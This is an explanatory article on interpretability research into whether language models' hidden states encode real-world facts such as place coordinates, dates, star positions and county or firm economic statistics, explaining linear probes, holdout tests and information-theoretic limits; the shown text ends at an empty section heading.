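# Do Language Models Encode Real-World Relations Beyond What Their Text Describes?

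## What "beyond the text" means and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, usually across trillions of words. As it processes a text, the network computes long lists of numbers, which often carry facts that the text does not contain. For example, a simple regression on the numbers a model computes from a town's name alone can often estimate roughly where the town is. Similar regressions estimate a county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) reported a widely shared view among the people who build these systems that models learn and use representations of the outside world, though at that time only weakly and sporadically. Researchers still dispute what the regressions show, partly because "beyond the text" can mean several different things.

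### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

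To study an entity (a particular thing with a name, such as a city or a firm), a researcher runs its name through the model and saves the hidden state at the name's last token. These models process text from left to right, so this hidden state is the first that can reflect the whole name. The hidden state at "San", for example, cannot reflect the "Francisco" that follows it. The choice of token matters for most names, since models usually split a name into several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that Pythia, a family of open research models, does this to 97% of the names in a large set of places and historical figures.

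Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through the Llama-2 models in this way and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tried bare names too, but mostly used unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They took the hidden state of each sentence's final token at layer 25, where their estimates were best on average.

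### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a property of the entity from the hidden state by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Put the hidden states of *n* entities into a table *A*, one row per entity, and the true values (latitudes, say) into a column *Y*. Both teams fitted the weights *W* by ridge regression:

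$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *I* is the identity matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which amounts to predicting each training entity's value from a fit to all the others and keeping the λ with the smallest errors. The prediction for a new entity is its hidden state multiplied by the fitted weights.

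The penalty alone does not make a good fit meaningful. Buckmann and colleagues had 3,142 US counties and 4,096 numbers for each. With more columns than rows, an unpenalized regression can generally match any set of labels exactly, random ones included. So only the score on held-out entities, which the probe never saw during fitting, counts as evidence. The usual score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

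Here $y_i$ is the true value for entity *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. According to the documentation for *r2_score*, a standard routine in the scikit-learn software library, a perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the mean for every entity scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Buckmann and colleagues relied mainly on a rank correlation, which measures only how well the probe ranks the counties.

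It also matters which entities the researcher holds out. A random split puts towns from the same country in both the training and test sets. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the hidden state might record only which country a place is in. The probe could still learn from its labels roughly where France is, and then put every French town there. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given each place's true country, which simply predicts the average position of that country's training places, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe can therefore score very high on a random split even if the model contains no map. The stricter test is a group holdout, which keeps whole countries, states or periods out of the probe's training data, as Buckmann and colleagues did with US states.

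### Four meanings of "beyond the text"

In the weakest sense, a fact is "beyond the text" if it is not in the prompt. A model can meet this standard through ordinary recall, as when it completes "The capital of France is" or when a probe finds a city's latitude from its name.

A stronger claim is that no single training passage states the fact, so the model must have combined several. Researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data. There is good evidence that models can do this in experiments. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models given further training on data that contained only implicit evidence of a fact could then state it without reasoning step by step. The claim is much harder to establish for a real county or company, because someone would have to show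 that the figure appears nowhere in the training text. Buckmann and colleagues argue more cautiously that even if an exact figure was not in the training data, a model may still have a general economic understanding of US counties that supports an estimate.

"Beyond the text" can also mean beyond simple word associations. Even if no sentence states a fact, it may be possible to infer it from the words that tend to appear near a name. To show that a model encodes more than these associations, a researcher has to compare it with a baseline that uses only them.

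In its most demanding sense, "beyond the text" refers to facts that nobody knew when the text was written, such as whether a firm would fail the following year. Testing for this requires control over the training cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends. Otherwise that text may include the outcome, a problem forecasters call look-ahead bias. One remedy is a chronologically trained model, whose training text all comes from before a chosen date. *Accounting for News* (2026), a study of company filings, uses a model of about four billion parameters whose training text ends in December 2013. If such a model's hidden states help predict an event in 2016, the outcome cannot have been in its training text. The probe's labels must also date from before 2016, because labels from that year would add information from the period being predicted.

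### The ceiling set by the corpus

One thing "beyond the text" cannot mean is beyond the whole training corpus. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If developers train a model on text alone, the world can affect the model only through that text, which gives a chain: world → text → model. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says

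$$I(\text{world}; \text{model}) \le I(\text{world}; \text{text})$$

No amount of processing adds information about the world that the corpus lacked. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, turn this into a minimum error rate. Take a question with *m* possible answers, and suppose the text leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Any model built on the text then errs with probability at least

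$$\frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m - 1)}$$

With 1,025 possible answers and 6 bits of uncertainty left, the bound is (6 − 1)/10, so the model is wrong at least half the time, whatever its size. Vandeventer and colleagues, who all work with a firm that builds a rival kind of system, use the bound to argue that language is the wrong material for quantitative work. The theorem does not settle that, because it does not specify how large η is. One analyst's sentence omits most of the table it summarizes, but thousands of other documents may supply much of the missing information.

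Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a similar limit on how much of a speaker's meaning can be recovered from text. When a builder shouts "Slab!", only the building site makes clear that a coworker should bring one, so no representation of the word alone can recover that meaning. They also note that developers now routinely add signals from outside the text, such as human ratings of answers. For those models, the chain holds only if "text" includes the extra signals.

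Even the most demanding of the four meanings is subject to the ceiling. A firm's failure in 2014 can be partly predictable from reports written in 2013, because those reports already contained signs of the troubles that caused it.

The inequality is also less restrictive than it seems, because it counts information that no practical method could extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied it to probes and concluded that the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, the word "Lisbon" already determines a latitude, because anyone with an atlas can look it up. But a probe fitted to a few thousand names cannot work out latitude from spelling. It needs the information in a usable form, which processing can supply.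 *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the inequality fails when one measures information by what a learner with limited data can use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point about limited computing power, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes a middle position, that computation can improve access to the information in the inputs but cannot increase the total. The open question is therefore what a model has made accessible from the material it was given.

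A probe's predictions depend on both the model's hidden states and the labels used to fit the probe, so they can contain no more information than the corpus and the labels together.

### An invented example

Suppose three cities, Norra, Mard and Sella, lie on one coast, and a corpus mentions them without ever saying where they are. It does mention their weather and food. The words "sleet" and "olive" appear near each city's name at the following rates per hundred mentions.

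| City | "sleet" | "olive" | Difference | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norra | 8 | 0 | 8 | 60° |
| Mard | 5 | 3 | 2 | 53° |
| Sella | 0 | 8 | −8 | 40° |

Suppose we fit a probe to Norra and Sella, using the difference between the two counts as its only input, and hold out Mard. Without a penalty, the best line is latitude = 50 + 1.25 × difference, which puts Mard at 52.5°, half a degree off. Ridge regression with λ = 32 and no penalty on the constant shrinks the slope to 160/(128 + 32) = 1, which puts Mard at 52°.

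The corpus word counts place Mard between the other two cities and nearer to Norra. The labels, not the counts, link sleet with 60 and olives with 40, and provide degrees as the unit of latitude. If a city at 50° south had the same counts as Norra, the probe would place it at 60° north, because it learned the link between sleet and latitude from one coast only. A group holdout can expose this kind of failure when a random split hides it.

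The probe went beyond the text in two of the four senses, because Mard's latitude was not in the prompt and no passage stated it. It did not go beyond word associations, since its only inputs were two word counts, and it did not predict anything that was unknown when the text was written.

### Static word embeddings

Real corpora contain thousands of such clues. Barenholtz found, for instance, that places farther east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred". The standard way to collect these clues is a static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from the company it keeps. The raw material is co-occurrence statistics. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their overall frequencies. The pointwise mutual information of the pair is

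$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

The score is zero when the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and log 2, about 0.69, when they appear together twice as often. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn only from these pairwise counts. In effect, these methods take a table of similar scores for every pair of words and keep its strongest patterns. The versions Barenholtz used represent each word with 300 numbers.

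These vectors are crude. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and the vector for a name of several words is just the average of those words' vectors. Static entity vectors instead represent each identified entity separately. They are learned in a similar way from the text around links to the entity's Wikipedia article, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France have different vectors.

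Static vectors are a useful baseline because they are crude. If a probe on them recovers a property, that property was available without any network processing the name, and Barenholtz reports that they support much of the published decoding. A better result from a language model is less decisive. The model learns from far more text and tracks how words relate in context, so it could beat static vectors through richer associations alone, without a map.

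### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same probe to predict it. The probe can score well on this control task only by memorizing each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For parts of speech, a linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it could memorize enough of the random labels to score 92.8% on the control.

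Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. They see no difference between learning the task and finding the information, so they argue that researchers should always use the best probe available. This follows if the aim is to measure total information, but it is less helpful for determining what information the model itself encodes in a usable form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still recommends considering selectivity when interpreting probe scores.

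Control tasks do not carry over directly to cities and firms. A probe cannot predict a random label for a city it has not seen, so holding out cities already blocks that kind of memorizing. A closer equivalent would assign a random number to each country. A probe could learn those numbers and apply them to new cities in familiar countries. Group holdouts address this weakness.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success is not direct evidence of how the model produces its output. The experiments Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a grammatical property never varied, which made it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict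 it. Elazar and colleagues found that deleting a property from the hidden states did not necessarily do much damage to the model's word predictions, even when a probe could predict that property accurately. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust hidden states, the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Testing whether a model uses a property therefore requires a causal intervention, which means changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

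### Three explanations

Gurnee and Tegmark defend the world-model view for space and time. On this view, a network that has to compress an enormous amount of text ends up with a coherent model of the world that produced the text, and probes find coordinates and dates because the network has built something like a map and a timeline.

Barenholtz offers word association as a potentially simpler explanation. On this view, neighboring places and contemporaries get similar hidden states because writers use similar words about them. A probe trained on labels can convert that similarity into coordinates even if the model contains no map.

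On the recall view, the training text already contained the answer, such as a published unemployment figure or what later happened to a company, and the hidden state carries a trace of it. Apparent inference or foresight is then memorization, and the apparent foresight should disappear for events after the training cutoff.

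## The case that models hold maps, timelines and a chart of the sky

The main support for the world-model view comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who set out to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2. They concluded that their evidence favors this view over the alternative that a language model learns a massive collection of correlations and nothing more coherent. Other researchers have since found geographic signals in many more models, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) extended the search to the night sky in *Sky sphere representation in language models*.

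### Six datasets of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of things with dates. The world dataset covers cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, since a model may never have learned about more obscure ones. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The artworks are songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines come from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020. The table gives R² on held-out entities for linear probes on the three sizes of Llama-2, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

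| Dataset | Entities | Probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
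| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every score rises with model size. Scores are lowest for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected, because few people write about individual schools and bus depots. They took the jump at 70B as a hint that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. Mid-sized models show little sign of that yet. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models coordinates within Los Angeles or London and asked for a description of the spot. Before any extra training, two of the three did worse than a description picked at random, and the third did only slightly better. This task is harder than probing because the model has to produce a description from the coordinates.

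The wording of the names probably helped some of the Llama-2 scores. About a quarter of the world places originally included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark kept that information and moved it to the front, so "Dallas County, Iowa" became "Iowa's Dallas County". Artworks were listed with their creators, as in "Stephen King's It", which narrows the date to the creator's career. However, they kept each creator's works on one side of the train-test split, so the probe could not learn King's dates from his other novels. Headlines can also contain strong clues to their dates, such as a mention of socially distanced pilgrims.

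Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the information lies along straight directions in the hidden state, with one direction for "farther north" and another for "later". They replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which could also detect nonlinear patterns. The network never raised R² by more than about 0.02, and it lowered R² on several datasets.

### Layers and prompts

The probes score poorly in the earliest layers, then improve smoothly through the first half of the network and level off. This pattern would appear if the network assembles a location as it processes the name, but also if the early layers only combine the name's tokens and identify the entity it refers to.

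Gurnee and Tegmark also tested smaller Pythia models, which scored much lower. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on about 2 trillion.

Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name barely changed the result, as did hinting that the place was in New York. Gurnee and Tegmark had reasoned that a model reading from left to right processes a name before any question that follows it, so training should favor a hidden state that is useful for any question. To their surprise, putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe less accurate. Writing names entirely in capitals also made it less accurate, probably because this breaks them into unfamiliar pieces. For headlines, the probe did better on a period added at the end than on the last word, which suggests that the model summarizes the sentence there.

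### Leaving out a country or a century

A probe could score 0.911 on world places from each place's country alone, so that score doesn't show that the model has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore reran their probes, each time leaving out of the training data every place in one country, state or borough, or every date in one century, decade or year.

They scored these probes by proximity error. Take the true location of Lyon and count what fraction of all places the probe puts closer to that point than it puts Lyon. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The results for Llama-2-70B were:

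| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probes recover the timeline much more reliably than the map when part of the data is left out. Leaving out a century barely increases the probe's error, while leaving out a country more than doubles it, and leaving out a borough raises it nearly to the level of guessing. This is partly because most of the missing centuries have neighbors on both sides, so the probe can interpolate between them.

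When countries were left out of its training data, the probe tended to put them on the correct side of the map but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark interpret this to mean that the model has its own coordinates, and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees for the countries it was trained on. They call this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result. If the hidden state records "in Europe" and "in the Mediterranean" as well as "in Italy", a probe that was never trained on Italy can still place it roughly.

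Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the same directions for different kinds of thing. When they left whole categories, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data, the average error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, but the error for artworks rose from 0.159 to 0.271. They also limited the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Even then, the probe could rank places and dates fairly well, although it needed many more components to reach a similarly good R². Rough position is therefore among the larger differences between names' hidden states, and a probe can find it without searching thousands of dimensions.

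Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, went further and did without a trained probe. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. They took two pairs of places from opposite extremes, subtracted one side from the other to get an axis, and ranked other places by how closely their vectors aligned with it. With one of Google's models, the correlation was 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude. Four places provide too little information to determine how the world's countries are arranged, so most of the ordering must come from the vectors themselves. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

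The same method ordered State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 quite accurately. On newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, however, an axis built from one period could order dates between its endpoints but not dates beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows the changing content of the news and is not an abstract measure of time. A probe that fills in a missing century could be relying on the same kind of gradual change in content.

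Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model", and add that coordinates are not a model of how the world works or of what causes what. They point to individual neurons that track place or date as stronger evidence that the network uses this information. They guess, but did not test, that the network stores positions as a mesh of reference points at several scales, and that larger models have finer meshes.

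### Do larger models have better maps?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested about a dozen families of models, including much smaller and older ones, on nearly the same list of world places. They used the prompt "Where is X in the world?" and read the hidden state at the end of the place's name. Even tiny models yielded a recognizable world map, and scores rose steadily with size within each family. But the largest BERT, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as large.

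Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to work with. To check whether that explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each hidden state to a copy of itself. The scores got slightly worse, so the team concluded that length alone was not responsible. This is a weak control, because a ridge probe can split each weight evenly between a number and its copy, which leaves the prediction unchanged and halves the penalty. Doubling the hidden state is then the same as halving λ, the strength of the penalty, and doesn't test whether a probe would benefit from extra numbers that differ from the originals. Cutting every model's hidden states down to the same number of principal components would be a better test.

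Their results on coverage are harder to explain away. Larger models were more accurate on every continent, but their errors were spread more unevenly across countries. The probes did better on countries whose names appeared often in a sample of Pythia's training text, while a place's population made no difference. If these models have a map, its detail depends on how much the training text covers each region, and larger models do not correct the imbalance.

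The more recent *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) probed 17 open models from five families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found no clear effect of size. R² for latitude and longitude was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and near zero with shuffled labels. The smallest model scored 0.53 and 0.67, and the largest 0.58 and 0.45. However, the study used only 45 major cities, so each probe learned from about 36 examples. That would explain both the lower scores and the lack of a trend. Even small models are trained on plenty of text about cities like Paris, so the advantage of a large model should appear mostly on the thousands of lesser-known places in the bigger dataset. The study therefore tells us little about the effect of size, though it is good evidence that the basic signal is not peculiar to Llama-2.

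### The night sky

From Earth, stars appear to lie on the inside of a sphere. Astronomers give their positions by declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether language models arrange the names of objects in the sky on a sphere like this.

To test for a chart of the sky, researchers used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars with proper names, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They used the center of each constellation's area as its position. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about nearness, such as "the closest constellation to X is" and "stargazers spot X right beside", none of which mentions coordinates. They ran the resulting 4,700 prompts through seven open models with between 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and saved the hidden state at the last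 token of each prompt.

At each layer they reduced the hidden states to their top principal components, usually eight. A linear regression then predicted three numbers for each object, its position on a sphere of radius 1:

$$x = \sin(\text{Dec}), \quad y = \cos(\text{Dec})\sin(\text{RA}), \quad z = \cos(\text{Dec})\cos(\text{RA})$$

where Dec is declination and RA is right ascension. They tested by leaving one object out at a time, fitting the regression to the other 187 and predicting the missing one. In six of the seven models this worked well. The best layers reached an R² of up to 65–85%, with median errors down to 12–21 degrees. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

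An error of 12 degrees is about the radius of a typical constellation. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, and a circle with a radius of 12 degrees covers about 1% of the sky. So the probe usually finds the right region of the sky, but not precisely enough to point a telescope.

Leaving out one object is a mild test because its neighbors stay in. The regression that predicts Betelgeuse's position, for example, is fitted to data that include Rigel and Orion, the constellation that contains both stars. Still, the hidden state probably records more than "in Orion", because the regression has only eight components as inputs. With eight weights and a constant per coordinate, it cannot fit a separate position for each of the 88 constellations, so the hidden states must already arrange the constellations in roughly the right shape. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would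 test this more directly.

The headline figures also somewhat overstate the result. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts, kept the kind that gave better results, and quoted ranges from the best layers. Neither choice could make a sphere appear in six models that had none, but new prompts might well score lower.

### Ruling out a flat chart and a solid one

A flat star chart has right ascension along one edge and declination along the other. Distances on this chart and on the sphere are similar for most pairs of objects, so a good fit to one does not rule out the other. They differ at the seam, where 360 degrees of right ascension becomes 0. Two stars on the celestial equator at 1 and 359 degrees are 2 degrees apart in the sky but 358 degrees apart on the chart, at opposite edges. The chart puts them farther apart than two stars at 90 and 270 degrees, which are on opposite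 sides of the sky.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this disagreement. They averaged each object's hidden states over the 25 prompts and computed the squared distance between every pair of objects, using the top eight components. Squared distances are convenient because, by Pythagoras's theorem, they add up across independent coordinates. That let them ask how much each coordinate contributes:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{c} w_c \, (c_i - c_j)^2 + \text{error}$$

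Here $D_{ij}$ is the observed squared distance between objects *i* and *j*. The index *c* runs over five coordinates, all scaled to the same variance: *x*, *y* and *z* from the sphere, and right ascension and declination from the chart. The weight $w_c$ measures how much each coordinate contributes. The regression cannot separate *x* from declination because they are almost the same quantity, so those two were counted together, and the test depends on the other three. The sphere's *y* and *z* had clearly positive weights, while the chart's right ascension had a weight of zero or below. That rules out a flat chart in the top eight components, although a fainter one could exist elsewhere in the hidden state.

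The layout could instead have been solid, with nearby stars close to the center of the fitted sphere and remote ones far out. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found only weak correlations between an object's distance from the center and its real distance from Earth. These correlations differed from model to model and barely reached statistical significance in one. The type of object did matter, with constellations farther out and stars closer in. Frequently mentioned objects, especially constellations, were also slightly closer to the center than rare ones. The models place these objects as they look from Earth, which is also how people usually write about them.

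Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe this is the first curved surface of more than one dimension found in a language model. Earlier work on cities weakens that claim. In the LessWrong post *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori pointed out that a globe is more useful than an atlas for working out distances, and proposed probing Llama 2 for three-dimensional coordinates of landmarks. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave three small models statements about where people live, followed by an unfinished sentence about who lives closest to whom. They then measured how well the hidden states for the cities fit a plane, a cylinder, a sphere, and a layout based on distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere fit best in all three models, by a modest margin. In Llama-3.2-3B it scored 2.29,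 against 2.12 for the runner-up (higher is better).

### Why the sphere fades with other prompts

With generic prompts, such as "the temperature of X is" or "X was first observed by", the sphere nearly disappears. The regression scores close to zero on the top eight components. With 32 components, the signal is weak and shrinks in later layers.

A likely reason is that Berdnikov and Liokumovich read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the network is about to produce the next word. If the sentence is about what lies near Betelgeuse, the candidate words depend on where Betelgeuse is, so position accounts for much of the variation among hidden states. Position is irrelevant if the sentence is about temperature, so other differences account for the top components. Gurnee and Tegmark read the hidden state at the end of the name, before any question could follow it, which may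 be why their results depended so little on the prompt. Tiblias and colleagues saw a similar effect with dates. The hidden states at the end of an unfinished sentence formed a circle, like a calendar, when the sentence was about who did something first, but the same dates fell into separate clusters when it was about who did it in a given season.

This also suggests that a model could produce the sphere without using coordinates. Betelgeuse and Rigel have many of the same neighbors, so sentences about their neighbors should lead to similar next words and therefore similar hidden states. Enough overlapping judgments of nearness would produce a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich lean toward this explanation and suspect that the sphere reflects closeness in the text as well as in the sky. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) develops the idea by deriving the sphere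 from the assumption that how often two objects appear together depends only on the angle between them.

### Better answers than the probe can find

Despite its failure, gpt-oss-120b had learned where many objects in the sky are. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for the right ascension and declination of the 100 objects that are not constellations, it placed over 70% of them within one degree. The other models that can reason before answering did about as well, and their answers were more than ten times as precise as those of the best probes.

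They also tested whether the format of the prompts caused the poor result. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on conversations in a special format, which the unfinished sentences did not follow. But the probe did even worse when they put the prompts into that format.

The comparison is not quite even, because a model that answers directly can reason for many steps first, whereas the probe gets eight numbers from one moment of processing. Star coordinates are also printed in catalogs, so the model may recall them like any other fact when asked, but a sentence about neighboring constellations doesn't prompt it to. Still, the result limits what these probes can show. A model may have information that a probe fails to find. Where a probe does find a sphere, the model must also use something else to answer precisely, because a sphere that is off by 12 degrees cannot give a position to within one degree.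 Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use the sphere for.

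## The case from firms and regional economies

Models that can reason before answering gave star positions far more precisely than probes could, but Buckmann and colleagues usually found that probes were more accurate for economic statistics. For example, a probe on Llama 3 8B ranked US counties by late mortgage payments much more accurately than the model's own answers did. Statistics like this also extend the case for world models beyond geography, because a county's share of late mortgages changes every year and few people write about it, whereas a city's coordinates are fixed and similar to its neighbors'.

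### Answers and probes on 46 statistics

The study, which Buckmann and colleagues published as a Bank of England working paper, covers five datasets from public sources.

| Dataset | Entities | Statistics | Blocks held out | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | 3,142 | 9 | 51 states (with Washington, DC) | 2019 |
| German districts | 401 | 13 | 38 larger districts | 2019 |
| UK districts | 374 | 8 | 12 regions | 2019 |
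| EU regions | 244 | 7 | 27 countries | 2019 |
| US listed firms | 1,986 | 9 | None | 2022 |

For each entity and statistic, the model completed an unfinished sentence with a number, and a ridge probe estimated the statistic from the layer-25 hidden state at the end of the same sentence. In each of 25 rounds, Buckmann and colleagues divided the states into five groups, fitted the probe to the counties in four groups and tested it on the counties in the fifth. They did not group firms in this way, so a bank in the test set could have many other banks in the training set.

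The scores below are rank correlations. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the entities in exactly the right order, 0 means the order is no better than random, and −1 means it is exactly reversed. Buckmann and colleagues preferred this measure because the model's answers included some extreme values that would distort other scores.

| Dataset | Statistic | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
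| US counties | Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| US counties | Life expectancy | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| US counties | Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| US counties | Income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| US counties | Two-bedroom rent | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| US counties | GDP per person | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| US counties | Mortgages at least 90 days late | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| US counties | Population growth | 0.41 | 0.51 |
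| US counties | Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| UK districts | Average house price | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| German districts | Government employees per 1,000 people | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| EU regions | Unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| EU regions | Burglaries per 100,000 people | −0.43 | 0.55 |
| US firms | Market capitalization | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| US firms | Total assets | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| US firms | Return on assets | 0.45 | 0.69 |
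| US firms | Price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| US firms | Cost-to-revenue ratio | −0.03 | 0.60 |

The probe did better than the model's answers on 39 of the 46 statistics, worse on six and equally well on one. The answers matched or beat the probe mainly on common figures such as population and unemployment, and the probe's advantage was largest on obscure ones. In the EU, the answers were also better on life expectancy, perhaps because the probe had no labels from the country it was predicting, while the model may have recalled whether people there tend to live long.

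The pattern also holds in other models. Buckmann and colleagues compared four models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on the counties and firms, and the probes improved steadily with model size. For the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, the probe's rank correlation averaged 16 percentage points higher than that of the model's answers. The gap was wider in the two smaller models.

### Why the answers were worse

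Part of the problem was that the model repeated a few values across many counties for statistics other than population. It gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. It gave every German district the same number of hospital beds, which makes ranking them impossible. The probe's predictions varied more, though they did not match the true figures exactly either. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training meant to reduce false statements may have made models less willing or able to make educated guesses.

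They also tried direct questions, five worked examples, and an instruction to think carefully. All of these did worse on average than the unfinished sentence. They then compared Qwen 2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, with QwQ, a version trained to reason at length. QwQ typically produced 1,767 tokens per answer, against eight for Qwen 2.5, but was not consistently more accurate. It did better on late mortgages, businesses per person and life expectancy, the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 did worst. A probe on Qwen 2.5 was still more accurate than either model's answers on most statistics.

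The reasoning was sometimes a plausible estimate from weak evidence. For the rate of late mortgage payments in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ's reasoning started from a national rate of 3–4%, included the possibility that damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 was still having an effect, and later put the national rate at about 1.8%. It then concluded that a county with economic problems might be somewhat above the state average. A probe could use the same kind of association between struggling places and late payments without any written reasoning.

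The comparison favors the probe, because it is trained on the true figures for about 80% of the entities and the model is given none. To see how much this mattered, Buckmann and colleagues fitted probes to smaller samples. With only 25 labeled entities, the probe outperformed the model's answers on most statistics, and its rank correlation was 5 percentage points higher on average. With 50, it did better on nearly all of them. The figures for 25 counties contain very little information about the other 3,117, so most of the information that separates those counties must come from the hidden states. The probe mainly uses the labels to learn which differences matter for each statistic.

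### What the county and firm probes leave open

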